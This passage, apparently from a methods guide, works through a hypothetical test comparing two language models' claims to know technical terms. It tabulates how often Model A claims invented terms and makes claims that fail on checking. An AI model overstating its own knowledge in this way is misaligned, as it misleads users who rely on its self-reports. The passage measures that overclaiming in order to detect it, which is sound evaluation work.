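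Step 4 needs new conversations because an earlier claim could influence the definition the model gives, just as stated intentions influenced models' later behavior in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues.

Suppose the stated penalty has no effect, so Models A and B still claim 58 and 51 terms. The tester might then report these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms claimed | 58 | 51 |
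| Lowest and highest total for one wording | 49 to 66 | 47 to 55 |
| Invented terms claimed | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Tested claims that held up | 20 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Tested denials that were false | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Estimated number of terms known | 41 ± 7 | 50 ± 5 |

Model A claims to know more terms, but Model B is estimated to know about nine more. The 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly one term to 18, so the evidence that Model B knows more is fairly weak. To be surer, the tester can grade the remaining 50 terms for each model, after which the estimate no longer depends on the models' claims.
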